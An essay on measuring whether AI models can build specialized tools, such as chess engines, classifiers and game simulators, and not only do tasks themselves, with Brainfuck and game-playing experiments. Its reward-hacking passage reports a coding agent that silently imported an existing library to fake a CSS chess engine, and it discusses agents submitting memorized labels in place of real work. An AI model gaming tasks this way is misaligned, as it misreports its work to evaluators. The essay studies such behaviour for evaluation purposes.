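# Measuring whether an AI system can build specialized tools, rather than whether it can do the task itself

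## Testing what a model does and testing what it can build

General-purpose AI models that play chess weakly can write programs that play it well. In July 2026, the strongest player in *ChessBench* (2026), a chess benchmark for language models, had a rating typical of a novice or casual player and still made illegal moves in some games. Yet Chessdom's *The LLMs revolution has arrived in chess?* reported that chess programs that language models had coded from a person's plain-English description had become strong enough for TCEC, the leading competition for chess programs.

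Chess is a clear example, but in other domains too, a model that is poor at a task may still be able to write a program, train a second model or assemble an agent that does the task very well. A simple evaluation of the task would miss this ability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. If the input is a chess position and the output is a move, the grade measures how well the model chooses moves, not how well it can write a chess program. This gap matters when judging how general a model is and whether it is dangerous.

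The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks, with narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones. Here, a *narrow system* is any program or trained model made for one kind of task, such as a chess engine or a model that predicts what a protein does. An *artifact* is what a general model builds and hands over for testing. It can be code, the weights of a trained model (the numbers it learned in training), or an assembled agent.

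Building usually takes more than one reply. The model has to run code, look at what happened and try again, and a language model in a loop of that sort is an *agent*. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, describe the loop for coding agents as planning, then using a tool such as a command line or a file editor, then reflecting on the result. The software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is the *harness*, or scaffold. Anthropic's engineers point out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together, so a poor building score may be the fault of either. (The software that runs and grades the tests is something else, an evaluation harness.)

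### Four kinds of test

Suppose a retailer's staff have sorted 10,000 product photographs into 50 classes, such as kettles, desk lamps and running shoes. Testers set aside 2,000 of the photographs and keep their labels secret. The other 8,000, with their labels, can be used for learning.

A *direct test* scores the answers or actions the model itself produces. Testers show the model the 2,000 photographs one by one, along with the list of classes and perhaps some labeled examples, and count how many it gets right. The model can reason about each picture for as long as the rules allow, but it cannot write a program to do the sorting.

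A *building test* scores the tool a model builds, using cases the model has not seen. The model works as an agent, with the 8,000 labeled photographs, a computer and, say, six hours to build a classifier. The testers then shut the agent down and run the classifier on the 2,000 photographs. The classifier's accuracy is the model's score. The model's own ability to recognize a kettle affects the score only insofar as it helped the model build the classifier.

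Testers must take care to keep the builder's own answers out of the score. *MLE-bench* (2024) gives agents machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent submits a file of predictions, and the rules require that a model separate from the agent produce them. Otherwise, the agent could fill in labels it had memorized in training without doing any engineering. To enforce this rule, the benchmark includes a tool that uses another language model to check the agent's logs for predictions the agent wrote by hand and calls to an outside language model. Testers need less of this checking if they run the artifact themselves on a machine with no network connection.

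In an *open-means test*, the model chooses how to do the task. It gets the labeled photographs, the 2,000 unlabeled ones and the computer, and has to return 2,000 labels. It might look at every picture, train a classifier, or train one and then look only at the pictures on which the classifier is unsure. Because the score depends only on the outcome, testers who want to know whether the model built anything have to read the transcript, the full record of what it did. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the outcome from the transcript with the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent reporting a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

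A *paired test* gives a model the same task twice, once to do directly and once to build a tool for. If the model labels 80% of the photographs correctly and the classifier it builds labels 93%, the result of interest is the 13-point gap. If the model gets 8,000 labeled examples when building but only the names of the classes when working directly, some of that gap comes from the examples rather than from building. The comparison also depends on how many photographs the testers choose, because direct work costs about the same for each photograph, while nearly all the cost of building comes before the first one. Training a classifier would usually make sense for five million photographs but not for fifty.

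### Three ways of building, and using what exists

The oldest way to build a narrow system is to write ordinary code. A programmer can write a basic chess engine as explicit steps that list the legal moves, search some way ahead and score the resulting positions. Acher and Jézéquel had two coding agents produce 34 such engines without giving them any chess knowledge or design advice. Such success suggests that the model can turn its knowledge of a task into a procedure, even when it cannot reliably carry out that procedure in its own reasoning. Ordinary code is poorly suited to the photographs, because nobody knows how to write explicit rules that tell a kettle from a teapot by pixel values.

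Training handles such cases. The model writes a fairly short training recipe, and the new model's competence comes from data and computing power and is stored in its weights. *Fine-tuning*, which takes fewer resources, means training an existing model further on additional data. Most engineers with 8,000 labeled photographs would probably fine-tune an existing image model. A good result here shows skill at running experiments, which includes choosing the data, noticing that a training run has gone wrong, and knowing when to stop.

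A builder can also assemble an agent around an existing model by writing instructions, tools and checks without changing the model's weights. For the photographs, the artifact might be a script that sends each picture to an off-the-shelf model with a guide to the classes that people confuse, and queries the model again when the answer looks doubtful. Much of the artifact's competence then comes from the existing model. If that model is a copy of the builder, the building test is close to a direct test with better instructions.

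Using a tool that already exists is a different ability from any of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model with access to a calculator app. Similarly, a model that downloads Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, and passes on its moves will beat any human player, but this shows only that the model can find and operate Stockfish. The ability to build a tool is valuable when no suitable one exists or the model can't access one, because knowing how to use existing tools doesn't help then.

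Much of a tool's performance can come from the material its builder started with. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026), language models adapted Stockfish to a desktop computer of the mid-1990s, and most of the resulting program's strength was already in Stockfish. A fair way to score such work is to credit the builder with the improvement over its starting material. In this case, that is the difference of roughly 350 rating points between a plain port and the tuned version at one second per move. Even a program written "from scratch" relies on a compiler and some libraries, so testers have to state what the builder may start from. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents train models on a single graphics card, sets strict limits. It forbids internet access and extra software packages, and allows pretrained weights in only one task.

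### Reading the scores

The 2,000 photographs the testers set aside are a *held-out test set*. If a builder could see them with their labels, it could hand over a lookup table that scored 100% but could not sort any new photographs. A milder form of the problem is data contamination, where a model's training data already included benchmark questions. *1GC-7RC* locks its scoring script and does the final scoring outside the agent's workspace, using an original copy of the script and the data.

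A *human baseline* is the score of people, or of a system people built, on the same task under stated conditions. The direct test and the building test need different baselines. The natural comparison is a shop assistant sorting pictures for the direct test, and an engineer given the same 8,000 photographs and six hours for the building test. A model could easily beat the shop assistant and lose to the engineer, or the reverse.

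Repeated attempts also count differently in the two kinds of test. One good artifact may be enough, because it can run again and again without its builder. A model that succeeds in only 20% of its attempts to build a classifier has about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten, which is useful if somebody can tell which classifier is the good one. Engineers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. A model that does the work directly has to get it right each time, which becomes less likely as the number of attempts grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

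*Reward hacking* is raising the measured score by a shortcut that does not do what the task intends. One of Acher and Jézéquel's agents was supposed to write a chess engine in CSS, the language that styles web pages, but its early drafts silently imported an existing Python library to play the chess. Exposing this required looking at the code, because the moves in its games were fine. But an unexpected solution can be legitimate. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Whether a shortcut is a hack depends on what the testers wanted, which they do not always write down.

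Chess results come on the *Elo scale*, which sums up a player's results in one number. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 200-point rating gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, or about three points out of every four games. A 400-point gap gives 0.91, or about ten points out of eleven games. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists .76 and .92 in its official table, which uses a slightly different curve. With a 1,000-point gap, the weaker player can expect about one point in three hundred games.

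Chess ratings are relative to the pool of players, so ratings from different pools are not exactly comparable. *LLM CHESS* (2025), another test of language models' play, ties its scale to chess.com, where the average user is rated about 611. Acher and Jézéquel rated their engines against a fixed panel of other engines. If a model's rating comes from one pool and its engine's rating from another, a 100-point gap between them means very little, but a 1,000-point gap probably reflects a real difference in strength.

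### Danger and generality

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Companies use the results to judge whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. The evaluation organization METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. Anthropic's policy at the time had one for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

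The most common threats in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Automating AI research is already about building. For the other two, a tester could look at what the model does itself, what it can build, or both.

How well a threshold works depends on the testers' *elicitation*, their effort to bring out a model's best performance. A model may have crossed the threshold without anyone knowing if it scored low because its harness was clumsy or it had too little time. Seven of the twelve policies state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. It is less settled whether that effort has to include letting the model build something.

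Should the ability to build specialized tools count in a measure of generality, and should it count in a measure of danger? The two questions may have different answers. A model that loses at chess but can write a strong chess engine either lacks an ability or has a way to make up for it, depending on how generality is defined. For danger, a model might fall short of a threshold when it does the task itself but still be able to build a narrow system that reaches it.

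## Arguments over whether building ability should be measured

The case for counting building ability toward generality is older than the agents that now build tools. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers kept mistaking skill at particular tasks for intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, but researchers learned very little about human thought from the win. Many people had expected to learn more, because a human needs planning, memory and a lot of study to play chess well. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn, which could have been applied to many other things. A program can play as well by searching through moves, without being able to learn anything.

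On this view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to the engineers who wrote it. Chollet says their program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper a proof is written on. Learning a skill from data doesn't make a program intelligent either, because enough data will produce skill at almost any single task. Even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one can "solve" a video game if someone can generate unlimited examples to fill it.

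### Intelligence as the production of skill

Chollet turned this idea into a formal model. A *task* generates situations, such as chess positions, and scores the responses to them. An *intelligent system* generates a *skill program*, which responds to the situations in the system's place. In each round of training, the system produces a skill program without having seen the next situation, and the program responds to that situation. The task then returns a score and some feedback, which the system uses to update itself. When training ends, the system produces a final skill program, and the evaluation tests only that program. Skill is a property of the program, defined as its average score over all the evaluations it might face.

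This is very close to a building test. In the example of the retailer's photographs, the 8,000 labeled pictures are the training situations, the agent is the intelligent system, and the classifier it builds is the skill program.

Chollet's distinction between system and program only loosely fits the distinction between building a tool and doing the task. He calls the split a conceptual device and says that a real evaluation would involve the whole system, adapting as it goes. A skill program can also stand for whatever a learner is able to do at a given moment, and need not be a separate file. A language model with fixed weights that answers chess questions could therefore count as a skill program, generated by a company's training process. On that reading, a direct test measures the company's artifact, and the intelligence behind a good score lies in the training process. In a building test,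 the model instead takes the role of the system that generates the skill program.

Chollet then defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skill. With some of his notation merged, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ v · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E) ]

Here v is the value of reaching a sufficient level of skill at the task. C is a training history that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability, so a system that succeeds only some of the time loses credit. The other three quantities are shares of a solution. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and H(S) its *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest description from which a computer could produce it. Then

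P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

is the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies, which Chollet calls its priors. E, experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, on the same scale. G, generalization difficulty, is the share still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the simplest program that was perfect in training.

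Extra information can't make S harder to describe (ignoring a small constant), so G is at most 1 − P, and the fraction G/(P + E) is at most (1 − P)/P. A builder that starts with nine-tenths of the solution can score at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, while one that starts with a fifth of it can score up to 4. The source code of many chess engines is public, so a language model trained on it probably starts with most of an engine. The model would score very low for writing another one, however well the engine played. It would score much higher for an equally good tool in a field where nobody had published one.

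The formula can't produce a score for a real model, because no general method exists for computing algorithmic complexity. Chollet's practical substitute was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on colored grids that are meant to be easy for people and hard to memorize. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises the worry that such a benchmark measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition but accepts that this is one manifestation of it. If producing new skill is even one part of generality, a test that ignores it is incomplete.

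Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, came to a similar view from software engineering. He describes AI systems as providers of *services*, tasks performed for a client, such as translating a document or steering a car. General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so he regards a general AI as a service that develops new services. In people, learning to program seems naturally distinct from programming a machine, because the learning happens inside the person's head. Drexler argues that this distinction doesn't hold in software, where developing a capability means implementing some system that has it, and the system that does the implementing need not change.

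If he is right, there is no deep difference between a model that gets better at chess and a model that produces a good chess engine. Drexler supports this by separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still solve hard problems. Learning and competence usually occur together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them, since each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software.

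Drexler's view gives more credit to systems that build tools than Chollet's does, because it doesn't discount for prior knowledge. It also focuses less on individual models. He argued that the world could have general AI capabilities without building a single powerful autonomous agent, and that the generality would lie in a pool of cooperating services, with people guiding the work. How well one model builds a classifier in six hours is only a small part of the capability he described.

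### The case for testing the model's own abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different idea of generality, defining an AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests, and gives each a weight of 10%. The ten include reasoning, visual processing, speed and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

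Hendrycks and colleagues test the abilities separately because a model can often get through a broader task by using a strength in one area to cover a serious weakness in another. They call this a "capability contortion," whether the model does it or the people deploying it do. Their two examples are using very long context windows (the text a model can take in at once) in place of long-term memory, and using external search to make up for unreliable recall. They write that such workarounds can create a "brittle illusion of general capability" and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally, which lets a system that retains nothing new still score points for speed. But he shares the suspicion of workarounds, and describes models as relying on long contexts and retrieval "to fake persistence."

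Neither example involves building a tool, but the same reasoning applies to tools. If a model can't tell a kettle from a teapot and trains a classifier to do it, it is using its strength in coding to compensate for a weakness in vision. If its vision score then went up, readers of the profile would wrongly conclude that the model could see well.

It is harder to say exactly where a model's own abilities stop, because the boundary seems to be a matter of degree. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that genuine long-term memory might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A model that trained such a module for itself would have built an artifact and, apparently, also gained long-term memory. The module would presumably count as one of the model's own abilities because it served everything the model did, whereas the kettle classifier works only on photographs of household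 goods.

They also object that some workarounds work badly, since long contexts are expensive and inefficient and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. That objection doesn't apply to a good chess engine, which is cheap to run and plays the last move of a long game as well as the first. But they are still right about diagnosis, because someone who wants to know whether a model can see, remember or reason has to test that ability without letting the model use a workaround.

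*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) seems at first to support direct testing. Its framework grades systems by breadth and by performance against skilled adults. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and evaluators can rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. By this standard, a general model that plays chess like a novice would seem to have failed at chess.

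"Levels of AGI" doesn't settle whether building ability should be measured. The first of its six principles, "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes," concerns what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism. On the face of it, a model that writes a chess engine and then wins with it has accomplished good chess. The paper also treats the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, since nobody can optimize a system in advance for every possible use. It leaves open whether a benchmark should allow tools, but that question concerns the people in the comparison, such as whether to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids. Its grid lists Stockfish as a superhuman narrow AI, but has no obvious place for a general model that plays chess badly and could write something like Stockfish.

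*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on that framework but moves closer to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues. It classifies the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match and calls for more rigorous comparisons with people.

Human abilities show why both sides have a point. Humans are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, as Chollet notes, because it takes more working memory than they have. But humans also built calculators. A psychologist measuring working memory would take the calculator away, while an employer who needs the answer would allow it. A single generality score can reflect only one of these approaches, but a profile of separate scores can include both. Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend publishing the whole profile, since a total of 90% could hide a complete lack of long-term memory. Such a profile could include a separate score for building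 ability that doesn't raise the scores for vision or memory.

### The lower-bound argument about danger

Most of this dispute doesn't matter when the aim is to measure danger. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, and define them by what the AI can bring about. One can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, and another can carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure. Chollet likewise accepts that performance on a specific task is the right measure when that task is the end goal. A safety tester cares about the result, not whether the skill was easy to acquire or came mostly from prior knowledge. A model that rebuilt from memory a harmful tool that others had kept out of circulation would score close to zero on Chollet's scale, but it should greatly worry a safety tester.

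The argument for testing what a model can build then comes down to an inequality. Let D be the model's direct score on some task and B the score of the best artifact it would build. Now give the model the budget and the freedom to do either, and let O be the best score it can reach. The model can still work directly, so O is at least D. It can also build, so O is at least B. Therefore

O ≥ max(D, B)

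Measuring only the model's direct performance, D, gives a lower bound on what it can achieve. If the model labels 80% of the photographs correctly and a classifier it builds labels 93% correctly, the direct test understates what the model can achieve by at least 13 percentage points.

The best score can exceed both the model's own 80% and the classifier's 93%, because the model can combine the two methods. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.20 × 0.07 = 1.4% of the photographs, and a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would reach 98.6%. The real score would be lower, because real rules are imperfect and both methods tend to fail on the same hard photographs, but a combination could plausibly beat 93%.

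All this is about what the model *can* reach, and whether it gets there depends on several premises.

The budget has to cover the better route in full, plus whatever the model spends finding out which route is better. A model that spends half its money on a classifier that never works may score lower than if it had gone straight to the photographs. Drexler points out that developers can put far more information, computation and time into making a system than the system needs for a typical job. A spending limit that is ample for answering questions may therefore be much too low for building a tool, and a well-funded attacker may have more to spend than the testers allowed.

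Data can be the main limit on what a model can build. A model needs little more than the rules to write a chess engine, but it can't train a classifier without labeled examples. In the fields that worry safety testers most, the necessary data might be secret or might not exist.

The builder also needs feedback. A chess engine can play thousands of test games overnight, but a tool will improve slowly if its predictions can only be checked by laboratory experiments.

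Finally, the model has to recognize that building is the better choice. Morris and colleagues count awareness of one's own limits, and the ability to choose a suitable strategy for learning, among the skills that generality requires. With scores of 80% for answering directly and 93% for building a classifier, a model that picked its method at random would average 86.5%. One that always answered directly would score 80%, however good its classifiers could have been. A person misusing a model can simply tell it to build something, so this premise matters much more when the worry is about a model acting on its own.

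The inequality holds even if B is always lower than D, but then it has no practical importance. Experiments are needed to find out how often B is higher than D, and by how much.

### How many uses make building worthwhile

Even where both routes give equally good answers, one may be much cheaper. Let K be the cost of building an artifact, d the cost of each direct answer and a the cost of each answer from the artifact. Doing a task n times costs n·d directly and K + n·a with the artifact. Setting the two equal gives the break-even number of uses:

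n = K / (d − a)

Suppose a classifier costs $30 to build, a direct answer costs $0.05 and an answer from the classifier costs $0.001. Each use of the classifier then saves $0.049, so building it becomes cheaper overall at the 613th use (30 / 0.049 ≈ 612.2).

| Photographs | Cost of direct answers | Cost of building and using a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.50 | $30.05 |
| 613 | $30.65 | $30.61 |
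| 2,000 | $100 | $32 |
| 5,000,000 | $250,000 | $5,030 |

If only one attempt in five produces a working classifier, and the builder can tell when it has one, the expected cost of building is $150 and the break-even point rises from 613 uses to 3,062. Counting the value of better answers lowers the break-even point. If each correct label is worth 10 cents, the classifier's 13-point advantage adds 1.3 cents of value per photograph, which reduces the original 613 uses to 484.

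Some artifacts never break even on cost. An assembled agent that calls the original model three times for each answer costs more per use than the model alone, so it is worth building only if its answers are better. If the model can't do the task directly, however much is spent, the formula doesn't apply, and building may be worthwhile even for a single use.

The formula also shows a weakness in small tests that let the model choose its method. With 50 photographs and these prices, a model meant to keep costs down should answer directly. Its score would fairly measure how it handles 50 photographs, but would be a poor guide to what someone could do with the same model and five million photographs.

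### Copying the artifact

A tool can also spread to people who could not have built it. Drexler writes that people pass on knowledge by instruction and study, while AI systems pass it on by download. He adds that a finished application doesn't need to include the machinery used to develop it. A small classifier can run on the laptop of someone who has no access to the model that built it and couldn't have trained a classifier alone.

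Safety controls on a model may therefore not cover the tools it has made. A company can refuse requests, monitor conversations and close accounts, but these measures don't affect a program already on someone else's computer. Copying also spreads the cost of building a tool across its users. If a hundred people share the $30 classifier, the group passes the break-even point once each person has used it seven times.

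The argument is weaker for some artifacts than for others. An agent that sends every request to the company's model stops working when the company cuts off access, but one that runs on a downloadable model keeps working. A copied tool also doesn't improve on its own, and its users may not know how to repair it. Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. A harmful tool that has to work against alert opponents might lose its value in the same way, unless someone with a capable model keeps updating it. A tool for a fixed problem, such as predicting a physical property, has no such opponents.

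### Objections

The most practical objection is that a good narrow system often exists already. A model that can write a chess engine doesn't help someone cheat at chess, because Stockfish is free and stronger. The same is true of any harmful task for which an effective tool is public. This is a good reason to measure only how much the model's tool improves on the best one the user could otherwise get. The objection is a weak reason to skip the test, though, because the tools that matter most for safety are those that don't exist yet or that their owners keep private. A list of existing tools also goes out of date, and a model that can build one tool may be able to build others that nobody thought to list.

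Another objection is that some harms are one-off acts. An attacker who needs to deceive one official or plan one break-in has little use for a tool that takes 613 uses to be worth building. For acts like these, direct performance is probably the better measure. But the n in the formula counts uses of the tool, and a single harmful act can involve many uses. One break-in may require searching thousands of files for a flaw, and one design may be chosen from a million candidates.

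A more technical objection is that some narrow skills may be almost impossible to train in isolation. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using small neural networks and strings of 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1. In each of four basic tasks, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits is odd or even. In a composite task, it must do the same for all sixteen of those bits together. A few extra control bits indicate which task to perform.

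When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When they mixed in the four basic tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. Their explanation is that a network can work out the four small answers in its first layer and combine them in the next, so it doesn't have to discover all sixteen bits at once. Only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the task, and they learned much more slowly. If real skills depend on one another like this, a builder that trains a tool only on its target task may fail, and a general model may be the only practical way to get the skill.

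Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. They point out that developers can train a self-driving car without the broad collection of text that a language model needs. A capable builder could also add the simpler tasks to the training data, as the researchers did, or avoid training altogether by writing code. The task is to tell whether a set of bits contains an odd number of 1s, so each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. A short program can solve these equations and identify the sixteen bits from a little more than 64 error-free examples, whereas a network failed to learn the skill from two billion.

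The builder can also start with a general model and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues compared ways of making a small network that recognizes only even handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. *Pruning*, which means removing parts of a larger network and retraining the rest, worked better than training from scratch or *distillation*, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. They tentatively found the same for small language models specialized in Python code. So the objection is strongest when the builder must train from scratch. A benchmark such as *1GC-7RC*, which allows pretrained weights in only one task, may underestimate what the same agent could build with freely available models.

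Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model's ability comes mostly from a large collection of task-specific mechanisms or from one unified algorithm. In the first case, builders should be able to extract the mechanisms they need and make narrow systems that are just as good as the general model. In the second, a narrow system that strong could be hard to make, and building would help least with the tasks that depend most on general reasoning.

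The tests themselves may also be dangerous. Morris and colleagues lean toward including dangerous capabilities in benchmarks, but warn that malicious actors could use a public benchmark to optimize for them. Asking a system to build a harmful tool adds another risk, because a success leaves a working copy on the testers' computer. Testers can isolate the machine and delete the tool, or use a harmless task that requires similar engineering. The harmless task is safer, but testers then have to show that success on it predicts success on the dangerous one.

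### Four positions

An evaluator could reasonably measure whether a model can do the task itself. This makes sense when assessing generality if, as Hendrycks and colleagues hold, the point is to find out which abilities a model has, including those it would otherwise work around. When assessing danger, it suits acts that happen once and depend on judgment in the moment. Direct tests are also easy to repeat and to compare with human scores. But their results may be far below what the model can accomplish with a day's work and a computer.

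Measuring the ability to build tools instead is closer to what Chollet and Drexler had in mind. The tasks would have to be unfamiliar to meet Chollet's standard, since otherwise the test would mostly reward recall of published code. A building test used alone would miss a model whose own answers are dangerous. It would also provide little information about conversation or advice, where people want the model itself to respond.

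Letting the model choose how to do the task fits the principle of Morris and colleagues that tests should measure capabilities rather than processes. It also comes closest to real use, where the model is free to write a program. But a low score is hard to interpret. The model may have been unable to build a good tool, or it may never have tried, perhaps because the test was too small to make building worthwhile.

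The remaining position is to test the model both ways, by having it do the task directly and by having it build a tool for the task, and to report both scores. This takes longer, since building requires hours and several attempts, but it shows whether a model that does poorly at the task can still build a good tool for it. The higher score is the one to use for safety decisions, where underestimating the model is usually the worse mistake. Even that score is only a lower bound, because neither test lets the model combine its own judgment with the tool it has built.

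## Experiments in which one model both builds and does the task

A few research groups have run paired tests or something close to them. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) asked six coding agents to write programs in four languages that hardly anyone uses. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to print the code in these languages, rather than writing it themselves.

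### Writing a program that writes the program

Each agent faced 80 short problems per language, such as adding two integers or sorting a list. It could test its code on its own computer any number of times but submit at most three times per problem, and a problem counted as solved only if one submission passed all six hidden tests. Models can solve nearly all of these problems in Python, so the difficulty came from the languages.

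One of them, Brainfuck, has eight symbols. They move a pointer along a row of cells, add or subtract 1 in the current cell, read or print one character, and repeat a stretch of code until a cell reaches zero. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255. The language has no variables or named functions. A program that reads "57" gets the characters 5 and 7 and has to convert them into the number 57.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and its handwritten 1,884-byte program failed. Opus then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, though the instructions hadn't suggested doing so. The generator eventually printed a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program that passed all six tests.

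With Python generators, Opus solved 64 of the 80 problems, and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 79. When the researchers banned generators, Opus's score fell to 27 and GPT-5.4's to 29. Both models still solved most of the problems when they wrote generators in other languages. Opus solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

A generator helps because a Brainfuck program depends on bookkeeping that appears nowhere in its code. To add 1 to a carry digit, the programmer has to know which cell holds the digit and where the pointer is. In the agents' generators, the cells have names, and code in the host language calculates how far to move the pointer. If the pointer is at cell 3 and the carry digit is in cell 11, the generator prints eight ">" symbols and a "+". Someone who inserts another cell into a handwritten program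 may have to correct every movement that crosses it, while a generator recalculates them all. Functions for reading, adding and printing numbers can also be reused across problems, so each bug needs fixing only once.

To enforce the ban, the researchers also took away the agents' shell, the command line through which they run other programs, and this may explain part of the drop. Losing the generators probably explains most of it, since in a separate run that allowed them, Opus solved 13 problems in the hardest tier and used a generator for every one. Scores also fell sharply on Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid. Sharma and colleagues don't claim the same for the other two languages, where the strongest agents could often write good programs directly.

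Both conditions end with a Brainfuck program, so even the direct route involves some building. The experiment measures how much a model benefits from making an intermediate tool for itself and reusing it. Over the first 20 problems, Opus solved more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 while producing less text, because it could write less for later problems once it had its own library of functions.

### Giving the tool to weaker models

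Sonnet solved only 12 Brainfuck problems, although it was also allowed to write generators. To find out what the weaker models lacked, the researchers gave them two kinds of help. The first was written advice, based on Opus's session, to write a generator, store numbers as decimal digits, and test many inputs before submitting. The second was the same advice plus a small library of helper code, taken mainly from Opus's work, with one piece from GPT-5.4. The library contained general-purpose code, such as functions for arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solved problems.

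| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | Unaided | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

With the library, Sonnet matched Opus's score, so it could evidently use such a tool. But it couldn't build one, even with a description of what to build. A model that can explain how to make a tool may therefore still be unable to make it, and testing only its plan would overestimate its ability to build tools.

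The result also supports the earlier argument about copying, since one model reached another's level by using its code. But the model receiving the code needs some skill of its own, and Haiku hardly improved. On Befunge-98, where the library was a simulator for checking programs, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 11 to 64 and Haiku's stayed at 4.

These differences barely showed up on ordinary coding tests. All six agents scored within 7 percentage points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in Python projects, but their averages over the four unfamiliar languages ranged from 11% to almost 100%.

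### Simulators that a search algorithm can play with

Doing the task is easier to separate from building a tool in games, because choosing a move requires no code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro at both on ten games. They invented four of the games so that no published code for them would exist.

In the building route, Gemini gets the rules in English and the records of five sample games between players who move at random, and writes a simulator in Python. The simulator lists the legal moves in a position, works out the position after a move, and determines when the game is over and who has won. The researchers' software turns the sample games into tests that each check whether the simulator reproduces something that happened in a recorded game. Gemini sees the errors from failed tests and revises the code until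 every test passes or it has made 500 attempts. Connect Four took two calls to the model on average, and an invented card game called Hand of War took 144.

Gemini's work is then finished. A standard algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, chooses the moves. Before each move, it plays 1,000 trial continuations in the simulator, concentrating on the moves that have turned out well so far. In card games, the search also needs code that guesses the hidden cards from what the player has seen, and Gemini writes that too. The researchers supplied the search algorithm, so Gemini built only part of the player.

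This player matched or beat Gemini's direct play in nine of the ten games. Gemini had the same rules and sample games when it played directly, but it often lost by forfeit, usually after an illegal move, because the game software didn't show players which moves were legal. Gemini forfeited all 200 backgammon games, 189 of 200 games in a variant of chess, and nearly every game of gin rummy. These results mainly reflect Gemini's ability to follow the rules rather than its strategy.

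Connect Four and a larger version of tic-tac-toe give better evidence about strategy. The simulator-based player won all 200 Connect Four games, only three of them by forfeit, and 182 of 200 games of the larger tic-tac-toe, none by forfeit. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the Connect Four comparison with a more recent OpenAI model, and the simulator-based player won 29–1. Ordinary tic-tac-toe almost always ended in a draw, as expected between competent players.

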